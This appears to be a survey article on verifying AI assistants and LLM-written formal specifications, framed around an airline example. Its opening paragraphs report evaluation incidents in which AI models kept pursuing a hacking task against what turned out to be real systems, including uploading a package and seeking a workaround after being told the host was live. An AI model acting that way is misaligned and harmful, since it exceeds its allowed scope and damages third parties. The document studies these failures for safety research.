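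Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with changes. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, stronger evidence that the network was real made it more likely to write that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. A line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route every time, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. An instruction can also lose much of its effect as the model continues to work. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

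Another model, which Anthropic used internally, did test whether the network was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the good outcome was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

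Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was also biased towards continuing their task. The false premise in their instructions made the harm possible, but the models could have avoided much of it by weighing the evidence properly. A developer should therefore not rely on a model to notice that its instructions rest on a mistake. An airline could make a similar error by telling its assistant that it is using a practice copy of the booking system when the connection is live.

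The incidents also show that a failure can be rare overall but common under certain conditions. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, involving six runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 96% chance of containing none of the six. In a later simulation of the conditions behind the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and that could not be solved within its scope. The company considers building tests that represent real use an open research problem.

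### What statistics can support, and what proof also assumes

Many uses of AI don't need extreme reliability. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be useful with that review but unacceptable without it. If the airline can restore a wrongly cancelled booking within minutes, a failure rate of 0.3% may be tolerable, especially if its staff make mistakes more often. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, where humans make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk.

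Statistical evidence also has an accepted place in safety work. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its most demanding safety level, though it also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system is much easier to assess if it receives inputs slowly in use but runs quickly in tests. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 months. Simulated customers can similarly speed up tests of a customer assistant by holding thousands of conversations at once, so running three million conversations would be expensive but conceivable.

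Littlewood and Strigini return to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, but argue that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer is right. In tests of AI agents, for example, Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. If the judging program cannot recognise a certain kind of wrongful cancellation, even 3 million passes are no evidence of how often that kind occurs. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them. How much anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

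Their earlier paper suggests designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear industry guidelines at the time, designers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection. Similarly, the US rule for large aircraft, which CustomsMobile reprints, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure be able to cause one. For the airline, code that refuses ineligible cancellations could provide the separate protection.

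A proof does not rely on a sample of test cases, but it still relies on assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof can contain errors and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 2011 they complained that nobody collected figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. A proof that Claude could reach only the exercise's machines would have been worthless if it had relied on the same mistaken description of the network.

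A test of 1,000 conversations gives almost no evidence about a combination of circumstances that arises once in a million, while a valid proof covers that combination as fully as the most common one. But even a complete check of the cancellation code doesn't show that every cancellation has to pass through it.

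## Translating requirements into formal logic

A proof needs a formal specification, and so far the airline has its rules only in English. English sentences often allow several readings. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) points out that in "Every request is followed by a grant", the grant could come in the same step as the request, in the next step or at some later time. A formal language has a different formula for each reading, so whoever writes the requirement has to choose one.

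Once requirements are in a formal language, a program can check whether they contradict one another, and a verifier can check a system against them. Writing them takes expertise, which largely confines formal requirements to critical and complex systems, according to *Formal requirements engineering and large language models* (Ferrari and Spoletini, 2025). *Working Document* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025), a survey of 94 papers, cites an estimate that formal notation often adds 30% to development time. If a language model could do the translation reliably, much of this expertise and time would no longer be needed.

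### From tests to whole languages

Formal specifications range from single examples to complete descriptions. Lahiri counts tests as formal specifications, the simplest kind, because a machine can check them. The table follows his range, adds temporal logic, and uses the cancellation rule as the example.

| Kind | The rule in this form | How a machine checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The program refuses to cancel an uninsured economy booking made three days ago on a flight that is running. | It runs the program on that booking. |
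| Pre- or postcondition | Whenever the cancellation function starts, the booking it receives is eligible. | It evaluates the condition each time the function runs. |
| Logical contract | For every possible booking, the function cancels only if the booking is eligible. | A verifier analyses the code without running it. |
| Temporal logic | At every moment, if the assistant cancels a booking, that booking is eligible. | A model checker explores the possible sequences of events, or a monitor watches one as it happens. |
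| Domain-specific language | The whole rule, in a notation designed for fare conditions. | A compiler generates the code from it. |

A precondition must hold before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition must hold when it finishes. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every repeated number, which gives 1, 3, 4. A postcondition that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list rules out the first answer.

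Language models can write such conditions. In work from 2024 that Lahiri describes, model-written postconditions caught about one in eight of several hundred real bugs in large Java projects, including some that Daikon, an established tool, had missed. Daikon infers conditions from what a program does when it runs, so it has no information about what the program was meant to do. Newer models would probably catch more bugs. But a postcondition can only catch a bug if it covers the faulty behaviour and somebody runs the program on an input that triggers that behaviour.

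### The cancellation rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how conditions change over a sequence of moments. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- G p: p holds now and at every later moment;
- F p: p holds now or at some later moment;
- X p: p holds at the next moment;
- p U q: p holds until q does, and q does eventually hold.

For each booking r, the cancellation rule is then

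G (cancel(r) → eligible(r))

In words: always, if the assistant cancels r, then r is eligible. Eligibility is shorthand for a longer condition, in which ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

eligible(r) = ¬flown(r) ∧ (recent(r) ∨ airline_cancelled(r) ∨ business(r) ∨ (insured(r) ∧ covered(r)))

Of the 64 combinations of these six facts, 29 make a booking eligible and 35 do not.

Writing the rule this way exposes ambiguities in the English version. The airline has to define "recent", including whether a booking made exactly 24 hours ago counts. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, found the same kind of gap in the safety requirements of a dialysis machine. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 requirements five times, and for 12 of them the translations were not all equivalent. One pair of requirements gave thresholds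 for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, without making clear which applied at exactly 200. The airline must also decide when to judge eligibility. Under the formula, eligibility depends on the time of cancellation, so a customer who asks five minutes before the 24 hours are up and then spends ten minutes answering questions is too late.

The direction of the arrow also matters. G (eligible(r) → cancel(r)) would require the assistant to cancel every eligible booking, even when the customer wants to fly, and would not stop it from cancelling ineligible ones.

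The requirement to secure a new seat before giving up the old one involves order, so it needs U:

G (replace(r) → (¬cancel(r) U confirmed(r)))

Suppose an airline requires that, after a customer asks to replace booking r, the assistant not cancel r until the replacement is confirmed. Translating "until" as the temporal operator U makes the requirement slightly too strict, because U also requires the confirmation to arrive eventually. If every other flight is full, an assistant that sensibly keeps the old booking violates the formula. The airline has to add "or the assistant never cancels r" as an alternative.

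Considerate treatment still has no formula. The airline can only formalise a proxy, such as its rule that the assistant acknowledges a death before it asks for booking details:

G (death_mentioned → (¬asks_details U acknowledges))

The logic is no harder than before, but a person or another language model has to judge whether a message mentions a death and whether the reply acknowledges it. An assistant that replied "Death noted" before asking for the booking number would satisfy the formula.

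### A translation pipeline

Few organisations would write such formulas by hand for a long document. A pipeline built around a language model typically divides the work into five steps:

1. The model extracts single requirements from the document.
2. It discards those that the formal language cannot express.
3. It translates the rest into formulas.
4. A parser or compiler rejects formulas with invalid syntax.
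5. A solver checks whether all the formulas can be true together.

Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues tested the first four steps in April 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*). They used three descriptions of robots working with people: delivering coffee, transporting goods with a human guide, and running a factory line. The formulas were queries for the model checker UPPAAL.

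| Stage | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 71 requirements that the researchers had identified | The model found 43 at least in part and missed 28. |
| Filtering | The same 71, of which 52 were expressible | It classified 63 correctly, keeping 49 of the 52. |
| Syntax | 72 queries | 69 compiled. |
| Translation | The same 72 queries | 25 were identical to the researchers' own, and a second model accepted another 31 as equivalent. |

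The translation accuracy of 77.8% is the sum of the last two figures (56 out of 72), so it depends heavily on the second model's assessments. In the factory scenario, that model accepted all 25 of the queries that compiled but differed from the researchers' version, raising accuracy from 20.6% to 94.1%. In the transport scenario, accuracy was only 56.5%. Many of the factory differences are probably harmless, since a query can check a robot's arrival using either its coordinates or the completion of its "go there" command.

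Each stage also received correct input from the researchers, so that mistakes could not accumulate. In real use they would. If the stages' success rates simply multiply, the share of requirements that come through all of them is about

0.61 × 0.94 × 0.78 ≈ 44%

This is only a rough figure, because some requirements need several queries and some of the 43 were partial matches. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) makes the same objection to tests of the longer route from requirement to verified code, arguing that good results on separate stages don't imply good results from start to finish.

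Most of the loss happens when the model extracts requirements from the text, before it translates them into logic. In the transport scenario, the model missed 15 of 26 requirements, including those about battery charge and human fatigue. It also added plausible constraints that the text didn't contain, such as a safe following distance.

The filter deliberately removes qualitative aims and anything the formal model can't observe, which is sensible because no query could check them. From the airline's list, it would keep the cancellation rule and drop considerate treatment. Somebody has to record what the filter drops, or the airline may mistake successful verification of the remaining rules for verification of the whole list.

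### What a solver can and cannot find

Andresel and colleagues built the fifth step into LTLGuard, a tool that aims to produce mutually consistent formulas. One of their examples has three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Any two of these can hold together; the first two are both true if nobody ever makes a request. All three cannot, and the solver reports this along with a small set of formulas that conflict on their own.

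The airline's requirements could conflict in this way. Finance wants the assistant to cancel only eligible bookings, and customer service wants it to cancel for any bereaved customer who asks. A solver would find these rules consistent, because both can be satisfied if no bereaved customer has an ineligible booking. It finds the conflict only if someone adds the statement that a bereaved customer with an ineligible booking will ask to cancel. Solvers are still much better at finding conflicts than models alone. In an earlier experiment that Beg and colleagues summarise, ChatGPT alone identified 33% of the conflicts in a set of requirements, and a model combined with a solver identified 80%.

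A reported conflict may also come from a translation error. When Andresel and colleagues reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model produced a formula meaning that nobody ever makes a request. The solver still reported a conflict, but between that formula and the requirement that some request will be made. With another wording, "requests are never granted", one version of the tool translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". This hides the conflict, because only one of the three formulas then has to be true.

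Consistent requirements can still be wrong. Hall and Eiers altered their 64 dialysis requirements one at a time, for example by changing a threshold or reversing an action. One change reversed the required response to dialysis fluid falling below 33°C, which was to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm. All 64 altered sets remained consistent. The researchers detected 63 of the changes by comparing each altered formula with the original, but a team writing its first specification has no correct original to compare with.

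The solver also flagged two of the original requirements as redundant. One of them specified what the machine should do when the fluid's conductivity went outside the permitted range. Another requirement stated that the conductivity must stay within a range, and the solver treated this as always true, so the emergency response could never apply. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the formalisation had turned something people wanted into an assumption about the world. An engineer who deleted the "redundant" requirement would have removed the protection needed if that assumption failed.

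### Which sentences models mistranslate

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six general-purpose models each translate 15 requirements from real documents five times, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. On a first attempt, GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time and GPT-5 mini 63%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

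The errors were concentrated in a few sentences, which were not the longest. All six models translated a complicated requirement about retrying a failed connection correctly every time, because its wording followed the order of the logic. Only 17% of first attempts were right for a much simpler rule, which allowed manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong answer meant "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which doesn't forbid override when one of the conditions does hold. The models also did badly (27%) on a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and others may only listen, often translating only half of it.

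The airline's cancellation rule combines a permission with an exception, and sentences of that kind were the hardest for these models to translate. Newcomb and Ochoa advise checking by hand any formula that contains an arrow.

Requirements that involve timing pose a different problem. *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, by Meng, Lorch and colleagues at GE Aerospace, describes a pipeline that uses a small model, with 7 billion parameters, so that it can run on a company's own hardware. The pipeline makes the task easier by replacing phrases with placeholders. It turns "If you are born, then eventually you will die" into "If P1, then eventually P2", translates that sentence, and then replaces P1 and P2 with terms from the project's glossary. This also ensures that "you will die" and "you died" become the same term wherever they occur.

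Of 19 requirements for an aircraft's landing gear, the tool translated nine perfectly and eight with one error, and got two wrong. All ten imperfect translations involved durations. To express that a door stays closed for "more than 7 seconds", the formula had to check each of eight successive seconds by repeating the operator X. The model's formula skipped the seventh second and checked the eighth twice. Ordinary code can write out these repetitions without error, and some logics, including the one UPPAAL uses for queries, avoid them by allowing time limits to be written as numbers.

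"Perfect" here means a translation matched the researchers' own formula. One of their formulas uses "until" to express that the landing gear may move only when all three doors are open. Under the usual meaning of "until" in this logic, the formula also requires the doors to open again and again for ever. Meng and colleagues are experts in this logic, so the example suggests how hard it would be for an airline manager to review the output.

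Accuracy also depends on the examples in the prompt. LTLGuard retrieves stored translations that resemble the new requirement. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it correctly translated 75% of 36 difficult sentences, but 15 of the 36 had the same structure as a stored example. After the researchers removed the overlapping examples, accuracy fell to 50%, or 64% if other reasonable readings counted as correct. When they changed the formula stored with an example, the model's translations changed in the same way. A company could use this to impose its own reading of an ambiguous phrase, but a mistake in a stored example would spread to every similar requirement.

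Other formal languages can be harder to translate into. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models translated English into a language for planning problems, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning.

### What a proof about code establishes

Suppose the airline has a correct formula and wants to prove that its cancellation code satisfies it. Until recently, writing the proof was the main obstacle. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature took about a person-year of re-verification.

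Language models have changed this quickly. Donaldson, who had largely left the field because its methods did not scale, says the sudden improvement came with the models of late 2025. A separate program checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a coding agent proved every result it attempted in an expert-level verification library, without help from an expert. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent built a working program around 1,859 lines of verified code, with no human guidance.

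Some pipelines turn prose into verified code. Lahiri describes 3DGen (2025), in which several models read the informal text of internet standards and write specifications in a language designed for data formats. An existing compiler then turns each specification into a parser (a program that reads incoming data) that is guaranteed to match the specification and to be free of memory errors. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. Data formats suit this approach because their descriptions are already close to formal. The guarantee doesn't cover the step from standard to specification, so if a model misreads the standard, the parser will contain the same error.

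*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) extended verification to everyday software maintenance by giving each of 500 real problems from public Python projects a formal specification and a verified solution. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the problems, as judged by hidden tests. The share fell to 58.2% when model-based auditors searched for inputs on which its solutions behaved differently from the known correct ones, so nearly a third of the solutions that had passed every test appeared to be flawed. Given a correct formal specification, the model solved 95.1%, although about a third of that gain came from learning which functions to change. Having the model write its own specification did not help, mainly because it tended to omit part of the required behaviour.

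One of the problems, in which a plotting library cut off parts of some histograms, shows what such a proof covers. The specification requires the program to compute the smallest box that contains every point, and the proof shows that the repaired code does so for any list of points. But the proof assumes that an existing function supplies all the points. It also applies to a version of the code written in the proof language Lean, while the library runs Python. The researchers tested the assumption on many inputs and compared the two versions on at least 100,000, but they did not prove that the assumption holds or that the versions always match. Ma and colleagues note that verified systems normally rest on such assumptions.

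A proof that the airline's cancellation function never cancels an ineligible booking would likewise depend on accurate records and a correct clock. It would not rule out the model sending a customer a message that the booking is cancelled without calling the function.

### Why the model itself is different

To verify the assistant in the same way, the airline would need a formula that describes acceptable replies and a proof that the model satisfies it in every conversation. Even with a formula, the proof would be difficult because there are so many possible conversations. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier which can only observe the model's answers may have to try them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token messages. Verification becomes practical only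 for a set of inputs with a compact description, such as the sentences that a small grammar can generate, and customers' messages are not limited to such a set.

A verifier that examines the model's internal calculations might not need to try every input. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that a neural network follows a precise sequence of instructions, as a program does, so in principle it can be formally verified. This is difficult in practice because even modest networks can have millions of parameters.

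Results for language models are still very limited. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified one skill, choosing the right closing quotation mark, in a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The proof covers only a declared set of inputs, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set. The proof also applies to a component they built and inserted, not to the mechanism the original model had learned.

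Researchers may be able to verify the software around a model much sooner than the model itself. In a new project called Keystone, Donaldson plans to use AI to build formally verified infrastructure for serving language models. A proof could show that a server runs the airline's model correctly and keeps customers' conversations separate, but the model could still give a bad answer.

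## Checking that a formal specification matches the intent

Proving that the airline's cancellation code satisfies its formula does not prove that the formula matches what the airline meant. No program can check this alone, because the intention exists only in people's heads and in ambiguous English sentences. Lahiri therefore considers the user the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Software can still find places where a formula probably differs from the intention and turn them into questions that someone who doesn't read logic can answer.

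### Too strict or too loose

A specification is sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. A faithful specification is both, so it permits exactly the intended behaviour. If the airline's formula allowed cancellations only in business class, it would be unsound, because it would reject the cancellation of an economy booking made an hour ago. If it forbade cancelling only those trips that had already begun, it would be sound but incomplete, because the assistant could cancel any other booking.

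Reviewers can easily miss a specification that is too loose. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, discusses one that GPT-4 wrote for the small programming problem of finding the elements that two lists share. It requires that every element of the result be in both lists and that no element appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", the best of their three labels.

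For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right result is 4, 5. The specification accepts this result and rejects 6, which is not in the second list. But it also accepts 4 alone, 5 alone and an empty list. Its first condition is a one-way implication (∈ means "is in"):

x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

This keeps wrong elements out of the result, but it does not require the shared elements to be there. A two-way implication does both:

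x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

Under the original specification, a program that always returns an empty list would come with a valid proof.

The airline's formula, G (cancel(r) → eligible(r)), is also a one-way implication, so an assistant that refuses every request satisfies it. That is acceptable in a rule meant only to prevent wrongful cancellations, but the airline also wants eligible customers to be able to cancel. A two-way implication would require the assistant to cancel every eligible booking, even when the customer wants to fly. The airline therefore needs a second formula that requires the assistant to cancel an eligible booking when the customer asks and confirms.

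Lahiri found the flaw in the list example automatically, using tests that pair an input with its right output. The specification counts as sound if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, a program changes each right output in up to five ways, for instance by dropping an element, and calculates

completeness = (wrong outputs that the specification rejects) ÷ (wrong outputs tried)

The list specification scored 0.6. Across 64 specifications, the scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels, but at least two others labelled "strong" were also too loose. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification required only that no difference exceed the result, so any large enough number would pass. The check also exposed mistakes in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

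Tests can only approximate soundness and completeness. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) points out that soundness concerns every state a program can be in, and completeness concerns every possible program. It uses a verifier to prove soundness against a reference program, and a set of deliberately faulty versions to stand in for all wrong programs. Both approaches need a trusted program or set of answers, and a team writing its first specification may have neither.

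The airline's cancellation rule depends on only six facts, so a manager could mark each of the 64 combinations as eligible or not, and a program could compare those marks with the formula. This would show whether the formula treats the six facts as the manager intends. It would not prompt the manager to consider long delays, because delay is not one of the six facts.

### Scoring the specifications that models write

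Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, measured both properties on 164 small programming problems with a framework called COINS. Experts spent several person-weeks writing a specification for each problem in Rocq, a system for writing and checking proofs. Six models then wrote their own specifications from the problem's description and a correct program. To pass, a specification had to compile, accept the right outputs of an average of about 756 tests per problem, and accept none of ten wrong outputs produced by faulty versions of the program. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, passing on 28.05% of the problems, and GPT-5 came second with 15.24%.

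The other 72% of Gemini's specifications were not necessarily wrong. COINS counts a correct output as accepted only if a model can prove in Rocq that the specification accepts it, and a proof may fail because the prover is weak. Gemini was also the best prover of the six, yet it completed these proofs for only 30.49% of the experts' specifications, so by this measure the experts did hardly better than the model. An earlier benchmark, CLEVER, requires much harder proofs, including one that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference. Its success rate is about 0.6%, too low to tell one model from another.

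The check on wrong outputs is more lenient. The model first judges whether the specification accepts a wrong output, and attempts a proof only if it judges that it does. If the model wrongly judges that the specification rejects the output, a loose specification passes. No specification from the six models passed the check on right outputs and then failed the check on wrong ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to thorough tests and simple problems, which make loose specifications unlikely, but the lenient check may also have missed some cases. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become much better at proofs, so scores would probably be higher for both models and experts if the test were repeated.

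Specifications written only to satisfy a verifier are much looser. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of Java methods, written by six models and two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they required nothing of the result. Only 35.6% both held in at least three-quarters of the checks on valid runs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong outputs.

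One accepted specification was for a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. Its postcondition covered only lowercase input and required only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would pass. Its precondition was too strict, excluding characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest acceptance rate but a more extreme version of this problem. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, so any code would satisfy the specification.

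When coding agents could see these scores as they worked, they wrote better specifications. The share that met the three-quarters standard rose from 60% to 75% for OpenAI's Codex on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code also improved, but the verifier accepted fewer of its specifications (74% instead of 86% on the first benchmark) because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove. The scores are approximate. Two human raters agreed with them on 67 of 100 specifications. The scores also treat a reference program's outputs as correct, so they cannot reveal a mistake in that program.

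### Specifications that copy the program's mistakes

A team usually wants a specification because it does not know whether its program is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested models in this situation. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 were incorrect. Each model received the problem description and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

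A faithful specification makes an incorrect program fail. But a program can also fail because the specification is wrong in some other way, and it can pass if the specification is too loose or contains the same error as the program. The researchers distinguished these cases by running each specification on up to 40 tests. The table shows the results for the 903 incorrect programs.

| Specification written for an incorrect program | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
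|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, so the program fails | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong, but the program still fails | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Follows the program's error, so the program passes | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Too loose to expose the error, so the program passes | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Each model wrote a specification classed as faithful for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. The specifications that let incorrect programs pass are fewer but more dangerous, because they come with a proof. Most of them repeated the program's error. Suppose the airline's policy allowed free cancellation for 24 hours, but a programmer had typed 48. A model that read both might write 48 hours into the specification, and the verifier would then pass the incorrect code.

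A pass is limited evidence that a program is correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 126 of the 500 correct programs and 33 of the 903 incorrect ones passed, so about a fifth of the programs that passed were wrong. That proportion would be lower in a collection with a smaller share of incorrect programs, but a team rarely knows how many of its programs are incorrect. A failure is little evidence that a program is wrong, because about three-quarters of the correct programs also failed.

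One reason for these failures is that a specification is easier to prove when it follows the code. In one problem, the description defines a shape step by step, with each size adding cells to the one before, and asks for the number of cells. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it used that formula as the specification, and the verifier proved it at once. When it was also given the description, it specified the step-by-step definition, which is closer to the requirement, but the verifier could not complete the proof. Across all the correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed 36.6% of the time when it had only the code and 25.2% when it had both. Selecting specifications by how often they verify therefore favours those that restate the program.

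Hiding the code does not solve the problem. When models saw only the description and the program's inputs and outputs, 9.3% of their specifications for correct programs passed, because a proof also needs details such as what stays true during each loop. Wang and colleagues tried a compromise. The model first works out the conditions from the description alone, then adds the details from the code. It then revises the specification using the verifier's messages until a second model judges that it matches the requirement. This raised the share of incorrect programs with a faithful specification from 24.95% to 29.49% across the three models. For GPT-5.5, however, the revisions reduced the number of faithful specifications from 256 to 251. The researchers suggest that continued repair can make a specification fit the faulty program more closely.

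The quarter is probably too low an estimate of what current models can do. The researchers disabled the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. They also could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 valid specifications, many of them complex, and counted none of these as faithful. If all 303 were faithful, the model's faithful share would be about 60% instead of 26%. People who checked a sample of 50 by hand judged 15 faithful, while the automatic method had found 7. But contest problems have unusually precise descriptions, and a typical business requirement would leave more to guess.

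GPT-5.5 also judged directly whether each program in a subset of 557 met its description, reasoning in ordinary language with a method called HoarePrompt. It accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. On the full set, its formal specifications had accepted 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the incorrect ones. The informal method is far better at recognising correct programs, but it accepts somewhat more of the incorrect ones, and its result is only a model's opinion.

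Another check is to have a model write the specification twice and compare the versions. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model translates the same request separately into two formal languages, and the result is accepted only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This should catch accidental slips. But the paper warns that models' errors are often correlated, and two versions that share a misreading will pass the check. If both wrongly assume that a long delay gives no right to cancel, only somebody at the airline can catch the error.

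### Asking about the cases where candidates differ

People can often judge a concrete case even when they cannot judge a formula. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that uses this ability to find out what a programmer wants. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every program on every test and asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly, so that either answer eliminates many of them. One request was for a function to recognise lowercase words joined by an underscore. The candidates disagreed about "aa_bb_cc", so the system would ask whether the function should accept it. A user who wants exactly two words would answer no, and TiCoder would discard every program that accepts the string.

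In the user study, 15 programmers (six from industry and nine from universities) each did three tasks, in which they had to find the one correct program among five or report that none was correct. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty programs, and the correct one came from a public set of programming problems. Participants were correct 40% of the time without questions and 84% of the time when they first marked two tests as right or wrong. They also found the work less demanding when they marked tests, and the time they took did not differ significantly. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they were correct 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without questions.

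Each condition had only 15 attempts, and the researchers chose tests that were sure to eliminate at least one wrong program. Part of the gain may come from having fewer programs to read. Still, two answers are little effort for such an improvement. In a larger simulation, a user who always answered correctly raised the accuracy of four models by about 46 percentage points within five questions.

Real users make mistakes, and one wrong answer eliminates every correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out themselves gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. They recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about.

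At the airline, the system could ask whether an uninsured economy passenger whose flight is nine hours late may cancel, but only if the candidates disagree on the answer. If every candidate ignores delays, no test separates them on that point, so the question never comes up.

### Accepting and rejecting sequences of events

Many requirements concern the order of events, so a single input and output are not enough to check them. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARTEMIS, a tool that shows people short sequences of events, known as traces. A model first splits the requirement into parts and proposes several readings of each in a restricted form of English, which ordinary code can turn into temporal logic. The user confirms that the parts preserve the original meaning. The tool then shows a trace that some readings allow and others forbid,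 and the user accepts or rejects it.

The paper's example is a rule for an aircraft that "shall latch an autopilot pullup" when a sensor exceeds its limits. This leaves open when the pull-up has to start and how long it lasts, and the model proposed nine readings. An earlier tool compared readings in pairs and could have needed eight traces to choose one. ARTEMIS looks for traces that eliminate about half of the remaining readings, and needed three. In general, the number of traces grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates:

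traces ≈ log₂(candidates)

A thousand candidates would take about ten traces. In tests on 218 real requirements from ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems, no requirement needed more than 11 traces, compared with as many as 93 for the earlier tool. The traces were short, averaging about three steps and three variables.

This would help with the airline's rule that the assistant must not cancel a booking until the replacement is confirmed. Few managers would notice that the formula with U is slightly too strict. But a manager can rule it out by accepting a trace in which every other flight stays full and the assistant keeps the old booking.

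Mendoza and colleagues used a simulated user in the comparison instead of human participants. It answered according to an expert's specification, so every answer was right. If a person had a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, and mistakes were independent, all 11 answers would be right only about 57% of the time. Checking many requirements would also be a lot of work, since a list of 50 could call for several hundred decisions.

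The candidates must also include a correct reading. For 14.22% of the requirements, up to 1,000 attempts by the model produced no reading that an expert considered plausible. The researchers added the experts' own readings before counting traces, which an airline could not do. The procedure would not by itself reveal that a correct reading was missing. Each trace divides the remaining candidates, so at least one survives whatever the user answers, and the last one left may be a wrong reading that no answer ruled out.

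### Ambiguities and conflicts as plain questions

A specification can also be faulty because its requirements conflict or leave a situation uncovered. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a feature of a commercial coding tool that checks for such problems before anyone writes code. A model first rewrites vague requirements so that they can be tested. It then translates each one into logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that mean the same thing. If nearly all the translations match, the tool uses that meaning. If they fall into a few large groups, it prompts the user to choose one, and if they scatter widely, it prompts the user to reword the requirement.

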